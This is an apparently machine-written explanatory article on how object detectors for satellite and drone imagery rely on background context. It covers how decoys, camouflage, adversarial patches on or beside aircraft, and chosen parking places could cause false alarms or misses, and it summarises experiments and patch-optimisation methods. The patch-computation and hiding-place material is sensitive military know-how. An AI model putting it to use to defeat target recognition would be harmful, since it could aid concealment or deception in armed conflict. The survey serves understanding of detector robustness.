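# Decoys and camouflage that exploit machine recognizers' reliance on background context

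## How surroundings affect what a machine recognizer reports

A machine recognizer is software that finds and names objects in images. Armed forces want it for overhead images because satellites and drones deliver more than people can look through. *CAD-Net* (Zhang, Lu and Zhang, 2019) gives the same reason for automating the analysis of satellite images in civil work such as urban planning and search and rescue.

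Military forces have long used camouflage to hide real targets and have built or painted decoys, which are false targets meant to be taken for real ones. Both practices were developed to deceive human observers. Recognition software's result may depend on a target's surroundings as well as on the target itself. An adversary could exploit this by putting a false target where a real one is likely, or by changing a real target's surroundings so that the software fails to report it.

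### From an overhead image to boxes and scores

The most important type of recognizer here is the detector, which draws a box around each object it finds and gives the box a label and a score. Many detectors belong to the YOLO family. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (Sapkota and Karkee, 2025) traces the family's development, and *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) describes the original version, whose calculations are simple enough to follow number by number.

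The program first resizes the picture to 448 by 448 pixels and divides it into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. For each cell, a neural network outputs two candidate boxes. Each box consists of five numbers: the two coordinates of its centre, its width, its height, and a confidence. The network also outputs 20 class probabilities per cell, one for each kind of object in the test dataset. Each is the probability of that class if the cell contains an object. That makes 30 numbers per cell and 98 boxes per picture, regardless of how many objects the picture shows.

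Most of those boxes are useless, so the remaining steps filter them. The program multiplies each box's confidence by the class probabilities, discards every result below a threshold, and removes boxes that duplicate a better one. An object therefore goes unreported if its score is below the threshold, even if the score is above zero.

In the 2015 version of YOLO, "confidence" combined the probability that the box contains an object with how well the box fits it. Later versions have a separate objectness score, which estimates how likely a box is to contain any object. According to *Attacking Object Detector Using A Universal Targeted Label-Switch Patch* (2022), those versions keep a box only if its objectness times its class score exceeds a preset value. Some newer detectors have dropped the objectness score. *TACO* (2024) reports that YOLOv8 omits it because it proved redundant. In *Network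 transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024), Bayer, Münch and colleagues could attack the objectness score in YOLOv7 but had to attack the class scores in YOLOv8 and YOLOv9. The score that someone must lower to hide an object therefore depends on the detector.

Systems that search large satellite scenes may need another filter at the start. The system in *R²-CNN* (2019) uses a classifier to discard pieces of the image that appear blank. This reduces false alarms, but the system misses any target in a discarded piece.

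### Why adjacent pixels enter the calculation

Most of these detectors use convolutional networks. Each layer produces a grid of numbers, and each number is a weighted sum of a small square of numbers in the previous layer, usually followed by a simple nonlinear step. If the squares are 3 by 3, a number in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, a number in the second layer on 5 by 5, and a number in the twentieth on 41 by 41. The region of the image that a number depends on is called its receptive field.

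A detector processes a vehicle together with its surroundings, without first cutting the vehicle out of the picture. The features it uses to draw a box around a truck have receptive fields that extend past the truck's outline, so the computation includes pixels from the grass or tarmac beside it, whatever they show. This is true even of a detector that first proposes a region and then classifies only that region, because earlier layers computed the region's features partly from pixels outside it.

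Pixels within the receptive field do not all count equally. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a pixel's influence by how much the output changes when that pixel changes slightly. A central pixel can reach the output by many paths through the layers and an outer one by only a few, so influence falls off from the centre roughly as a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve. For the simplest network, with n layers, equal weights in squares of k by k and no nonlinear step, they derived the width of that curve:

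standard deviation = √(n(k² − 1)/12)

With 20 layers and 3-by-3 squares, this gives a standard deviation of about 3.7 pixels. The receptive field is 41 pixels across, but about 95 percent of the influence along either axis comes from a band about 15 pixels wide. Targets in overhead images are often small, and when a target is narrower than this band, the ground around it fills part of the most heavily weighted area.

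Real detectors have much wider fields than this toy case. Luo and colleagues found that layers which shrink the grid widen the effective field considerably, and that in some networks the field grows during training. It also depends on the input, so a detector has no fixed radius beyond which surroundings stop mattering. Designers of aerial detectors often try to widen the field. *R²-CNN* attributes false alarms to an effective field that takes in too little context, and *ScopeMamba-YOLO* (2026) surveys remedies, including larger squares and attention, a mechanism that relates every part of the image to every other. Attention over the whole image takes a lot of computation at the high resolution that small objects need. According to Sapkota and Karkee's description, which is based on preliminary results, the largest YOLO27 model uses attention only in the deeper layers, where the grid is coarse.

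The ground directly beside a target can therefore affect almost any of these detectors, while a runway several hundred pixels away affects some of them far more than others.

### How training images link objects to places

A receptive field allows surroundings to affect a network's output, but whether they do depends on the weights set in training. People mark objects in a large set of images, and a program compares the network's output with their marks and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. DOTA, one of the aerial datasets on which Zhang and colleagues tested their detector, has 2,806 images with more than 188,000 marked objects in 15 categories, including planes, ships, helicopters and two sizes of vehicle. The error measure scores only the boxes and labels, regardless of which pixels the network used to produce them, so if nearly all the planes in the training images stand on concrete,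 concrete becomes useful evidence for "plane".

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates this effect with keyboards. In ordinary photographs, a keyboard nearly always has a monitor behind it, and the monitor may be easier to detect, so a network can learn to score "keyboard" largely from monitor pixels. Removing the monitor from the picture then lowers the keyboard score, while removing the keyboard leaves it quite high. *Impact of Label Types on Training SWIN Models with Overhead Imagery* (2023) cites similar earlier findings that classifiers used water or sky to identify boats or planes.

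A detector also learns from the parts of training images that contain no object. Redmon and colleagues point out that most grid cells in most images are empty, and that training on each empty cell pushes its confidence score towards zero. The combined effect was strong enough to destabilize training, so they gave confidence errors from empty cells a weight of 0.5, against 5 for errors in the position and size of boxes. If launchers never appear in school playgrounds in the training images, every playground in the set trains the network to report no launcher on such ground. This is an inference from how the error measure works, and a given network may have learned the association weakly or not at all.

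Reliance on background context is often useful. Redmon and colleagues say that by processing the entire image, their network "implicitly encodes contextual information". They report that it mistook background for objects less than half as often as Fast R-CNN, which classified candidate regions. The two detectors differ in many other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from context.

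Designers have a particular reason to want recognizers to use background context in overhead images. Seen from far above, a ship may be a pale smudge with little texture or contrast, and Zhang and colleagues observe that even a person would struggle to identify one from the cropped region alone. The surrounding harbour walls and neighbouring ships make it clear what the smudge is. *Context-Aware Aerial Object Detection* (2024) adds that objects in aerial images mostly lie on one plane and overlap little, so their relations to each other and to the ground stay stable.

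Zhang and colleagues built a detector that uses an object's surroundings as well as the object itself. A conventional region-based detector labels a candidate region from that region's features. Theirs adds features from the region's neighbourhood at several scales, and a single vector that averages features over the whole image and is the same for every candidate region in it. They say the network learns "certain priors" from this vector, such as that ships lie in seas and rivers and that helicopters hardly appear in residential areas. *Remote Sensing Object Detection Meets Deep Learning* (2023), a review, describes a system that uses the scene more directly. A classifier sorts each piece of the image into one of three scene categories, and a vehicle detector made for that category then processes it. If the classifier got the scene wrong, the wrong detector would process the vehicle.

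### What an adversary can change, and to what end

An adversary can alter the target's appearance, the adjacent pixels, or the scene context. Scene context is the kind of place an object is in and what else is there, such as a runway, a tree line or vehicle tracks. The aim may be a false alarm, where the detector reports a target that is not there, or a miss, where it fails to report one that is.

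One of the tools is the adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a detector err. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, demonstrated the idea on classifiers, which label an image without drawing boxes around objects. Their program adjusted a pattern until it produced a chosen label across many images, positions, sizes and rotations. One classifier labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 percent confidence. When they laid the printed patch on the table, the label changed to "toaster" with 99 percent confidence. A picture of a real toaster, used as a control, worked far less well, because the patch contained more of the features that the network weighted heavily.

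An on-target patch lies on the object it is meant to hide from a detector. An around-target patch lies beside or beneath the object and leaves it uncovered.

| Example | What the adversary changes | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Inflatable launcher at a tree line | Appearance of a false target, in a scene context that suits it | False alarm |
| Adversarial patch on an aircraft's wing | The target's appearance | Miss |
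| Patterned sheet under an aircraft | Adjacent pixels | Miss |
| Real vehicle parked where none is expected | Scene context | Miss |

The inflatable launcher is a decoy. An adversary placing a decoy usually chooses a scene and leaves it unchanged, but may add to it, for instance by making vehicle tracks that lead to the tree line. Observers have reported many decoy vehicles in the war in Ukraine.

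The sheet leaves the scene context unchanged, with the aircraft still on an airfield and the runway and other aircraft in view. It is easy to confuse with the misplaced vehicle because neither method changes how the aircraft or vehicle itself looks. In *CBA*, Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed such a pattern, which surrounds an aircraft without covering any of it. They call it a contextual background attack, though in the terms used here it changes adjacent pixels.

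Moving a vehicle to a new scene unavoidably changes the pixels next to it as well as the context. A launcher that moves from a tree line to a supermarket car park, for example, is bordered by asphalt and white lines instead of grass. If a detector misses it there, the miss alone does not show which change caused it. An experiment can separate the two only by holding one fixed while varying the other.

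Patches can also serve the opposite aim. *DPatch* (2018) distinguishes a patch that makes a detector err on the real objects in a scene from one that makes it report a chosen class. An adversary may also settle for a wrong label, as in the label-switch attack on cars, because someone searching for launchers would miss one labeled "bus".

### Torralba's formula for contextual priming

The idea that a scene should raise or lower the expectation of an object is older than the present generation of networks. Torralba, in *Contextual Modulation of Target Saliency*, gave it a mathematical form. He divided the information in an image into local features, which belong to the spot under examination, and contextual features, which summarize the structure of the whole picture. With O for an object of a given class, position, size and pose, Bayes' rule yields:

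p(O | local, context) = [p(local | O, context) / p(local | context)] × p(O | context)

The left side is the probability that the object is there, given everything in the image. The last factor, p(O | context), is the probability of the object given only the scene, before anyone examines the spot. In a living room it is close to zero for cars, and Torralba concludes that a search for cars need not start there. The numerator of the fraction measures how well the spot's features fit the object. The denominator measures how common those features are in such a scene, with or without the object, so features that are rare for the scene make the spot stand out.

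Torralba further divided the expectations that a scene creates about a class of object into whether one is present, where in the picture it is likely to be, and its likely size and shape. He tested these parts on ordinary photographs. In 81 percent of the test scenes, his model correctly predicted whether people, furniture, vehicles or trees were present from 60 numbers describing the whole image, without examining individual objects. Its high-confidence predictions, which covered at least half of the pictures for each category, were right 95 percent of the time. In a separate test of location, the regions it selected for finding heads covered a third of the image on average and contained 87 percent of the heads. *Contextual Priming for Object Detection* takes the same approach, using correlations between the low-level statistics of a whole scene and the objects in it.

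Torralba's method suppresses target-like patterns in inconsistent locations, which he considered a merit. This removes false alarms when searching for cars in street photographs, but it causes misses when an adversary deliberately parks where cars are not expected. One of his illustrations shows a detection error that arose because the model had misidentified the context.

### An invented example in odds

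The effect is easiest to follow in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 80 percent, for example, gives odds of 4. When Torralba's rule is written in odds, the denominator of his fraction cancels. The odds of a launcher, given the setting and the appearance, then equal the odds given the setting alone multiplied by a factor for the appearance. That factor is how many times as often that appearance occurs with a launcher as without one.

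The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the prior odds of a launcher at a given spot are 1:10 in an expected setting and 1:1000 in an unexpected one. A real launcher's appearance multiplies the odds by 200. A decoy's appearance is a little less convincing and multiplies them by 50. The system raises an alarm when the odds reach 4:1. Suppose also that appearance and setting are independent evidence, so each appearance factor is the same in both settings.

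| Object and setting | Calculation | Resulting odds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real launcher, expected setting | 1/10 × 200 | 20 | Correct alarm |
| Decoy, expected setting | 1/10 × 50 | 5 | False alarm |
| Real launcher, unexpected setting | 1/1000 × 200 | 0.2 | Miss |
| Decoy, unexpected setting | 1/1000 × 50 | 0.05 | No alarm |

The system reports both the real launcher and the decoy in the expected setting, and neither in the unexpected one. Appearance favours the real launcher by a factor of four, but the setting changes the odds by a factor of a hundred, so a decoy in the expected setting has 25 times the odds of a real launcher in the unexpected one.

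Changing the threshold does not fix this. Raising it to 10 removes the decoy and keeps the real launcher beside the trees, but still misses the one in the unexpected setting. Lowering it to 0.2 catches that launcher, but also flags anything in the expected setting whose appearance at least doubles the odds. A patch on the target would lower the appearance factor instead. To hide the real launcher in the expected setting at the original threshold, the patch would have to cut that factor from 200 to below 40.

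This result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Torralba made half of that assumption, as an approximation, which is that a launcher of a given class, size and pose looks the same wherever it stands. The other half is that places without launchers produce launcher-like shapes equally often in every setting. This is doubtful, because a forest edge with logging trucks produces many such shapes and an empty beach produces hardly any. A launcher-like shape would therefore be stronger evidence on the beach, so an unexpected setting can make a target stand out even though a target is less likely to be there. If the shape's factor rose from 200 to 4,000 on the beach, the odds would reach 4 and the alarm would sound.

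### Why a neural network need not behave like the formula

The formula multiplies two separate bodies of evidence. An ordinary convolutional detector does not separate them. The same weights process the vehicle and the ground, and the ground's influence may vary with the vehicle's appearance or even determine the result on its own. In Torralba's scheme, local features that do not fit the object rule it out, however suitable the scene, whereas the network in the keyboard example still gives a high score after the keyboard has gone. Networks can also neglect context that should be decisive. *Context-Aware Aerial Object Detection* shows an aerial detector, ReDet, reporting a ship on top of an airplane.

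A detector's score is also not necessarily a probability. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a detector as calibrated when, for example, its reports with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80 percent of the time. A threshold of 0.8 corresponds to the odds of 4 in the example only if the detector is calibrated. The survey finds that detectors often become miscalibrated when the images differ from those used in training. Their scores are then too high or too low, and the error varies by class, size and region. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) reports that detectors built on deep networks are miscalibrated even on familiar kinds of images. It also notes that a missed object gets no score, so when a detector reports nothing, the user can't tell how likely it is to have missed something.

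Even a calibrated network's priors would come from its training set. If that set shows launchers mainly at parades and on test ranges, the network will be more likely to report launchers in those settings, wherever the enemy actually deploys them. An adversary who plans around where a military analyst would expect a launcher may therefore misjudge where the network is likely to report one.

An unexpected setting may also be out of distribution, meaning unlike the images on which the recognizer was trained. With a low prior, the formula gives low odds there unless the appearance is very strong evidence. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that classifiers of a very common type almost always give high-confidence answers far from their training data. Their result concerns classifiers and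 inputs that may be much stranger than a launcher in a car park, but it is still a reason not to assume that a detector will report low confidence on unfamiliar ground. The detector could as easily report a wrong label with high confidence.

When the patterned sheet under an aircraft works, it does so because the network's sums include the pixels next to the aircraft, and someone has computed values for those pixels that lower the score. The sheet doesn't fit naturally into the formula, because it isn't part of the aircraft and is hardly evidence about the kind of place, which is still an airfield. A detector could be vulnerable to the sheet whether it used scene context exactly as Torralba prescribed or ignored runways and tree lines entirely.

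Researchers therefore need to measure how closely a particular detector follows the formula, for instance by changing the background behind an object while keeping the object's pixels fixed. *ContextShift* (2026) is a benchmark for context dependence in detectors.

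## Image experiments that change only the background

In most of these experiments, researchers cut an object out of one photograph and paste it into another. Pasting leaves hard edges and mismatched lighting, which may cause recognition errors on their own, so a sound experiment compares pasted images with other pasted images.

### Random backgrounds and the worst background

For *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues sorted photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection, into nine broad classes such as dog, insect and vehicle, with 450 test images in each. They used a program to cut out the objects and paste them onto new backgrounds. In one test set, each object's background came from its own class, so a dog might appear in the scenery from behind a different dog. In another, the background came from a random class. Both sets have pasted edges, so the difference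 in accuracy between them reflects the kind of background.

One of the classifiers they tested, a ResNet-50 network trained on these nine classes, had the following results. Random guessing would be right 11 percent of the time.

| Test images | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 96.3% |
| Object on another background from its own class | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 75.6% |
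| Background alone, with the object removed | 43.6% |

Pasting an object onto a different but still typical background lowered accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and using a random kind of background lowered it by another 14. Across all the classifiers compared, the second drop ranged from 6 to 22 points and tended to be smaller for more accurate classifiers.

Xiao and colleagues also searched for the background most likely to mislead the classifier about each object. For 87.5 percent of the objects, at least one background made the classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. The most effective insect background made the classifier label 52 percent of non-insect objects as insects, but most insect backgrounds did so far less often.

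The researchers chose real backgrounds from existing photographs, rather than computing them pixel by pixel as the designer of a patterned sheet does. A driver also chooses a background when he parks a vehicle, and he needs no printing and no knowledge of the detector's internal workings. But the researchers found the worst background by trying many on the classifier under attack, and a driver has few parking places and usually no access to the enemy's software. He could test backgrounds on his own side's detector, but would then depend on transfer, meaning that a choice that works against one detector also works against another. If he can't test any, the 14-point loss from a random background is a better guide to what he could expect than the 87.5 percent.

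### Objects transplanted into a scene

Adding an object to a scene can also change what a detector reports about the other objects. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an elephant out of one photograph and moved it around a picture of a living room. A version of Faster R-CNN, one of the strongest detectors of the time, missed the elephant at several positions and labeled it a chair at one. With the elephant in some positions, the detector also missed a cup and a book elsewhere in the room, and it labeled a chair as a couch.

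To count such effects, they moved pasted objects in 5-pixel steps across 29 images from the COCO collection of everyday scenes. At each position, they matched the boxes around the original objects with the boxes from before the change. They counted a position as affected if the average overlap fell below half, with unmatched boxes counting as zero. They found that 20.6 percent of positions were affected. In many of these, the pasted object covered part of another object. Among positions where it covered nothing, 4.5 percent were affected. This remaining effect may come from wide receptive fields, or from the step that removes duplicate boxes, where a change to one box can determine whether a neighbouring box is kept.

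In a smaller test of adjacent pixels in the same work, YOLOv3 labelled a partly visible cat "zebra". Blacking out everything outside the cat's bounding box did not change the label, but when Rosenfeld and colleagues also blacked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label became "cat". Adding random noise outside the box then changed it to "dog". Random noise does not depict a scene, so scene context cannot explain this last change.

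Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that the abrupt edges of pasted objects may be out of distribution. They had no equivalent of Xiao's same-class backgrounds to measure how much those edges contributed.

### Current detectors

*ContextShift* covers five detectors, from Faster R-CNN, which dates from 2015, to a YOLO26 model. Its main test uses 1,079 COCO photographs that each contain a single object, and replaces everything around the object with a photograph of a real place. A score measures how well object o suits place p:

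score(o, p) = log[P(o, p) / (P(o) × P(p))] / −log P(o, p)

P(o, p) is the share of photographs, in a collection of about 1.8 million, that contain object o and show the kind of place p. P(o) and P(p) are the shares for the object and the place separately. A score of zero means the two occur together as often as they would by chance. A pizza scores 0.87 in a pizzeria and −0.18 in a Zen garden.

On the new backgrounds, misses rose by 90 percent for Deformable DETR, 159 percent for YOLO26 and 227 percent for Faster R-CNN, with the other two detectors in between. False alarms fell by 33 to 61 percent, probably at least in part because the benchmark uses only backgrounds without detectable objects, which leaves little for a detector to mistake for one.

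Lowering the alarm threshold caught the misplaced launcher in the invented example, but here it recovered only some of the missed objects because the detector often produced no usable box. In the least suitable fifth of the pairings, the share of objects that received a reasonably well-placed box, whatever its score, fell by 22.5 percent. Where a box remained, its score fell by only about 3 percent.

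Detection also did not keep improving as the place became more suitable. It was best near a score of zero, and in the most suitable fifth of places, usable boxes were again 9.9 percent rarer than in the original photographs. Torralba's formula would suggest a steady improvement. *ContextShift* suggests that detectors learn narrow expectations about size, lighting and position in familiar scenes, and that pasted objects violate them.

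The same pattern appeared, more weakly, in unedited photographs, so pasting cannot fully explain it. Among 36,335 objects in COCO pictures, the detectors missed 29 to 66 percent more objects in the fifth with the least suitable backgrounds than in the middle fifth, and 8 to 23 percent more in the fifth with the most suitable backgrounds. However, objects in odd places may also be smaller or partly hidden, which could explain some of the misses.

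Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, ran a similar test on 35 classifiers, pasting objects from 918 classes onto 1,137 backgrounds. They ranked the pairings by how differently ten trained classifiers represent the pasted object and the background's original object. Accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower on the least similar pairings than on the most similar. The decline persisted in every model after they controlled for the object's size and position and for visible seams around it.

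Two of their results complicate the choice of a hiding place. When they measured the mismatch between object and background by the meanings of words instead, the accuracy curves looked quite different, so a place that seems absurd to a person for a missile launcher may not confuse a network. On a minority of backgrounds, more often human-related scenes than natural ones, accuracy rose as the mismatch grew.

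The effect has clearly not gone away since 2020, but it is hard to say whether it has shrunk, because these experiments use different pictures, classes and measures. Xiao and colleagues found that better classifiers lose less accuracy when the background changes, which suggests that it has. In *ContextShift*, the oldest detector had the largest rise in misses, but YOLO26 had a larger rise than Deformable DETR, which is about five years older. These are relative increases, so a detector that rarely missed anything to begin with can show a large one.

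### Models that combine vision and language

Vision-language models give written answers to questions about images, and an analyst could use one to check a detector's reports. Their reliance on background varies with the model and the picture. According to *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), the scene helps these models identify objects that belong in it and makes it harder for them to identify objects that do not. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) reports that LLaVA named 62 percent of objects correctly in the full scene and 71 percent with the background removed, whereas InternVL did better with the background. How clearly the object appears may matter as much as the model. In *Response Wide Shut?* (2025), removing the background improved recognition when the object was clear but reduced it when only the object's silhouette remained.

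Other tests concern false alarms, in which a model reports an object that is absent. *SpurLens* (2025) searches pictures for cues that cause them, such as a bird feeder for "bird". Across COCO categories, models reported absent objects at least five times as often in pictures rich in such cues as in pictures without them. If military recognizers behave the same way, vehicle tracks and earth banks might help make a decoy register as a real vehicle, though nobody has shown this for military recognizers. In *Seeing without Looking* (2026), a program replaced an object with a different one, and models still said that the original was present in 27 to 63 percent of cases. Some of these answers may reflect a general tendency to say "yes" rather than the influence of the surroundings. The models in that test had at most 32 billion parameters, and the largest commercial systems may behave differently.

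### Cars and seals from above

The evidence so far comes from everyday photographs, mostly taken at eye level. Mundhenk, Konjevod and colleagues studied context in overhead images in *A Large Contextual Dataset for Classification, Detection and Counting of Cars* (2016). Their dataset, Cars Overhead With Context, has 32,716 cars from six regions in Canada, New Zealand, Germany and the United States. It also has 58,247 other objects, many of which the team picked because they are easy to mistake for cars, such as boats, trailers and air-conditioning units. Each pixel covers 15 centimetres of ground, so a car is 24 to 48 pixels long.

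Mundhenk and colleagues retrained the GoogLeNet network several times to decide whether a car stood at the centre of an image patch, each time with a different amount of the surroundings visible. The test set held 79,447 patches, including rotated copies. Accuracy rose until the visible square was 192 pixels wide, about 29 metres, and then fell slightly. The network did well even with little context, and the researchers estimate that context might help only in the 1 or 2 percent of cases where trees, shadows or poor visibility make a car hard to identify. Some of the early gain was probably not due to context, because the smallest square, 32 pixels wide, cut off the ends of longer cars.

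This experiment measured how much useful information the surroundings add, but because every car stayed where it was, it could not show how often a network errs when the surroundings mislead it. The difficult 1 or 2 percent matter more in a military setting than in a car park, since camouflage is meant to turn easy targets into difficult ones.

Aghakishiyeva, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring*, swapped backgrounds in overhead images. They trained a YOLOv9 detector on 1,897 drone photographs to find harbour seals in Glacier Bay, Alaska. They then placed the seals from each of 44 photographs into 15 artificially generated environments, making 660 images. The detector missed the seals in only 42 of them, or 6.4 percent.

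The seals in those misses seem to have escaped detection through ordinary camouflage, by resembling or disappearing into their surroundings. Beaches caused the most misses, at 31.8 percent, followed by rocky and winter scenes, where sand, rocks or snow sometimes obscured the animals' features. Offices and cities, about the least likely settings for a seal, caused virtually none, so the pattern does not fit the idea that things are harder to detect in unlikely places.

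Two features of the design may make the detector look more robust than it is. The test used only photographs in which the detector had already found seals with a confidence of at least 0.40, so it left out the hard cases where context might matter most. The team also padded each cut-out by three pixels, which kept a thin rim of the original background around the seal when the rest of the scene was replaced.

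In the same study, the researchers created something close to a decoy by replacing seals with boats in the original scenes. The detector labelled 10 of the 20 plausible-looking boats as seals, which the researchers attribute to similar textures and outlines. Placing the same boats in other scenes would have shown how much the ice and water contributed.

### Military vehicles in radar images

The closest evidence on military targets comes from synthetic aperture radar, which builds an image from reflected radio waves. For more than 25 years researchers have tested radar recognizers on MSTAR, a public set of images of ten vehicle types, including the T-72 tank. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained classifiers on full images, on images with a square around the vehicle blacked out, and on images that showed only such a square. He repeated this with ATRNet-STAR,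 a newer set of 40 civilian vehicle types.

| Images | Full image | Background only | Vehicle and nearby ground only | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same scenes in training and test | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new scenes in test | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

In the MSTAR background test, the classifier still identified the missing vehicle nearly three times out of four when only a frame 16 pixels wide remained at the edge of each image. Accuracy was almost the same with a smaller square blacked out, so the useful information was not confined to the pixels beside the vehicle. Earlier researchers traced the problem to the ground, which is the same in the training and test images, so a classifier can learn to recognize the ground on which a T-72 stood. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning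 in SAR ATR* (2023) also found that classifiers overfit to the MSTAR background, and pointed out that the dataset's own test images do not reveal the fault.

A classifier trained only on backgrounds must use them, so its score does not prove that an ordinary classifier does too. Two earlier experiments that Shaya cites are stronger evidence. When Belloni and colleagues removed the background from images given to a trained classifier, its accuracy fell from 98 to 33 percent, nearly as far as when they masked the vehicle. Geng and colleagues report 50 to 60 percent accuracy after swapping the backgrounds of test images.

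The new-scene test used radar recordings of real vehicles in each place, so it involved no background swapping. Shaya trained on vehicles on sandstone and bare soil, and tested on others in factory, urban and woodland scenes. Hiding the background raised accuracy from 22.8 to 30.8 percent, which shows that the background had been misleading the classifier. A newer model, SARATR-X, had already learned from about 180,000 radar images, but it relied slightly more on backgrounds in familiar scenes and also failed in new ones.

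However, background explains only a small part of that failure. The classifier that saw just the vehicle and nearby ground was right 94.7 percent of the time on images from the training scenes, but its accuracy fell by 64 points in the new scenes. The visible ground may account for some of that loss, since the visible square was 80 pixels wide and a typical vehicle's box was only 45.

### From these experiments to a parked launcher

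None of these experiments tests whether a detector can find a military vehicle in an optical overhead image after the ground under it is changed. The radar classifiers only identified the type of vehicle in images that already contained one. A detector that confuses one type of tank with another because of the ground may still detect a tank.

Military recognizers could depend on background more than everyday ones do. In *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection*, a 2026 review from Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues note that large, representative sets of military images are often too expensive or impossible to collect. A small set from a few sites can easily show each vehicle on only one kind of ground, as MSTAR does. Targets may also span fewer pixels than the cars in Mundhenk's images. At 50 centimetres per pixel instead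 of 15, those cars would be only 7 to 14 pixels long, and their surroundings would be more useful for recognizing them.

The seal detector is a reason for doubt, because its designers trained it for one target in one region and it still worked with city and office backgrounds. Training methods that weaken the link between objects and backgrounds could also reduce the effect.

The objection about pasting applies to military images too, but pasting can understate the effect of a new setting as well as exaggerate it. Pasted edges can cause errors that a parked vehicle would not, but a pasted vehicle also lacks the shade, mud and overhanging branches that a real one picks up in a wood. In Shaya's test, where the vehicles actually stood in different places, most of the loss remained after he hid the background.

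## Experiments with adversarial patches placed on the target

On-target patches change only the target's appearance, so a miss cannot be caused by a change in the background. These experiments are the natural comparison for around-target patches, which must fool the recognizer while the whole target remains visible.

Most of the detailed results for overhead images date from 2020 to 2022 and concern detectors now several generations old. These results show how the method works and what limits it, but their success rates are out of date.

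### Size, position, number and colour

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues digitally added computed patterns to aircraft in overhead images. The team came largely from TNO, a Dutch research institute, and included staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence. They point out that camouflage nets cannot easily cover something as large as a plane, but that hiding it from people may be unnecessary if software searches drone footage first and shows an operator only what it detects.

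They adapted a method that Thys and colleagues had developed to hide people from YOLOv2. At each step, a program places the current patch on every marked aircraft in a batch of images, with random rotation, noise and changes of contrast to imitate real photography. It then runs the detector and adjusts the patch's pixels to reduce the following quantity, while the detector's weights stay fixed:

L = α L_nps + β L_tv + L_obj

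L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. L_nps penalizes colours that a printer cannot reproduce, and L_tv penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which stops the patch from turning into fine noise. The constants α and β weight these two penalties. Aircraft in overhead images can point in any direction, so the program rotated the patches through 360 degrees, and the finished patterns were mostly circular.

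The images came from DOTA, cut into squares of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. The team used 2,200 squares with aircraft to compute the patches and 850 to test them on a YOLOv2 detector already trained on DOTA. Each patch took about 30 hours to compute on one graphics card.

Adhikari and colleagues measured the results by average precision (AP). Recall is the share of targets that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Lowering the minimum score for reporting a target usually raises recall and reduces precision. AP combines the two over all thresholds, and is 100 percent for a detector that finds every target without a false alarm. The researchers counted as targets only the aircraft that YOLOv2 had reported in the original images with a score of at least 0.4, so its AP on those images was 100 percent by definition.

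Any patch placed on an aircraft hides part of it, which could itself affect recognition, so the researchers repeated each test with a patch of random noise as a control. The table gives patch sizes as fractions of the width and height of the aircraft's bounding box.

| Patch | Size | AP with random noise | AP with computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 0.2 × 0.2 | 52.3% | 5.6% |
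| Small, on the aircraft | 0.1 × 0.1 | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 0.2 × 0.2 | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large patch worked best overall. With the threshold set so that one report in five was a false alarm, YOLOv2 found none of the aircraft that carried it. But random noise of the same size removed nearly half of the AP, so even an improvised covering, such as the tyres that crews have laid on Russian bombers, might have hidden some aircraft from this detector. The small patch is better evidence that the pattern itself matters, because it took up 1 percent of the box's area and lowered AP by 56 points more than noise did. The large patch lowered AP by only 16 points more than noise when placed beside the aircraft.

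Splitting the small patch into two smaller ones with about the same combined area brought no improvement. When the team added a penalty for colourfulness, based on a study in which people rated images, the resulting muted patch lowered AP much less than the colourful one of the same size.

Adhikari and colleagues also shrank the large patch to the small size without recomputing it. The shrunken patch lowered AP by 23.6 points more than noise did, less than half the effect of the patch computed for that size. An adversary would therefore need to know the patch's rough size relative to the aircraft before computing it. They expected a printed patch to work about as well as a digital one, but had not tried one on a real aircraft.

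### A patch that scales with its target

Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, tested ten detectors instead of one. Their method is called AP-PA, for adaptive-patch-based physical attack. It sets the side of a square patch from the width w and height h of the target's box:

side = √(r × w × h)

Here r is the chosen ratio of the patch's area to the box's area. If r is 4 percent, an aircraft in a 50-by-50-pixel box gets a patch 10 pixels wide, and one in a 100-by-100-pixel box gets a patch 20 pixels wide. One pattern can then cover the same share of a fighter and an airliner.

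The second change is to L_obj. Adhikari and colleagues lowered the highest objectness score in the image, so each step depended on a single detection. AP-PA lowers the mean objectness score of all the objects that the detector still reports after removing duplicate boxes. It leaves out class scores, because lowering the score for "aircraft" tends to raise the score for another class.

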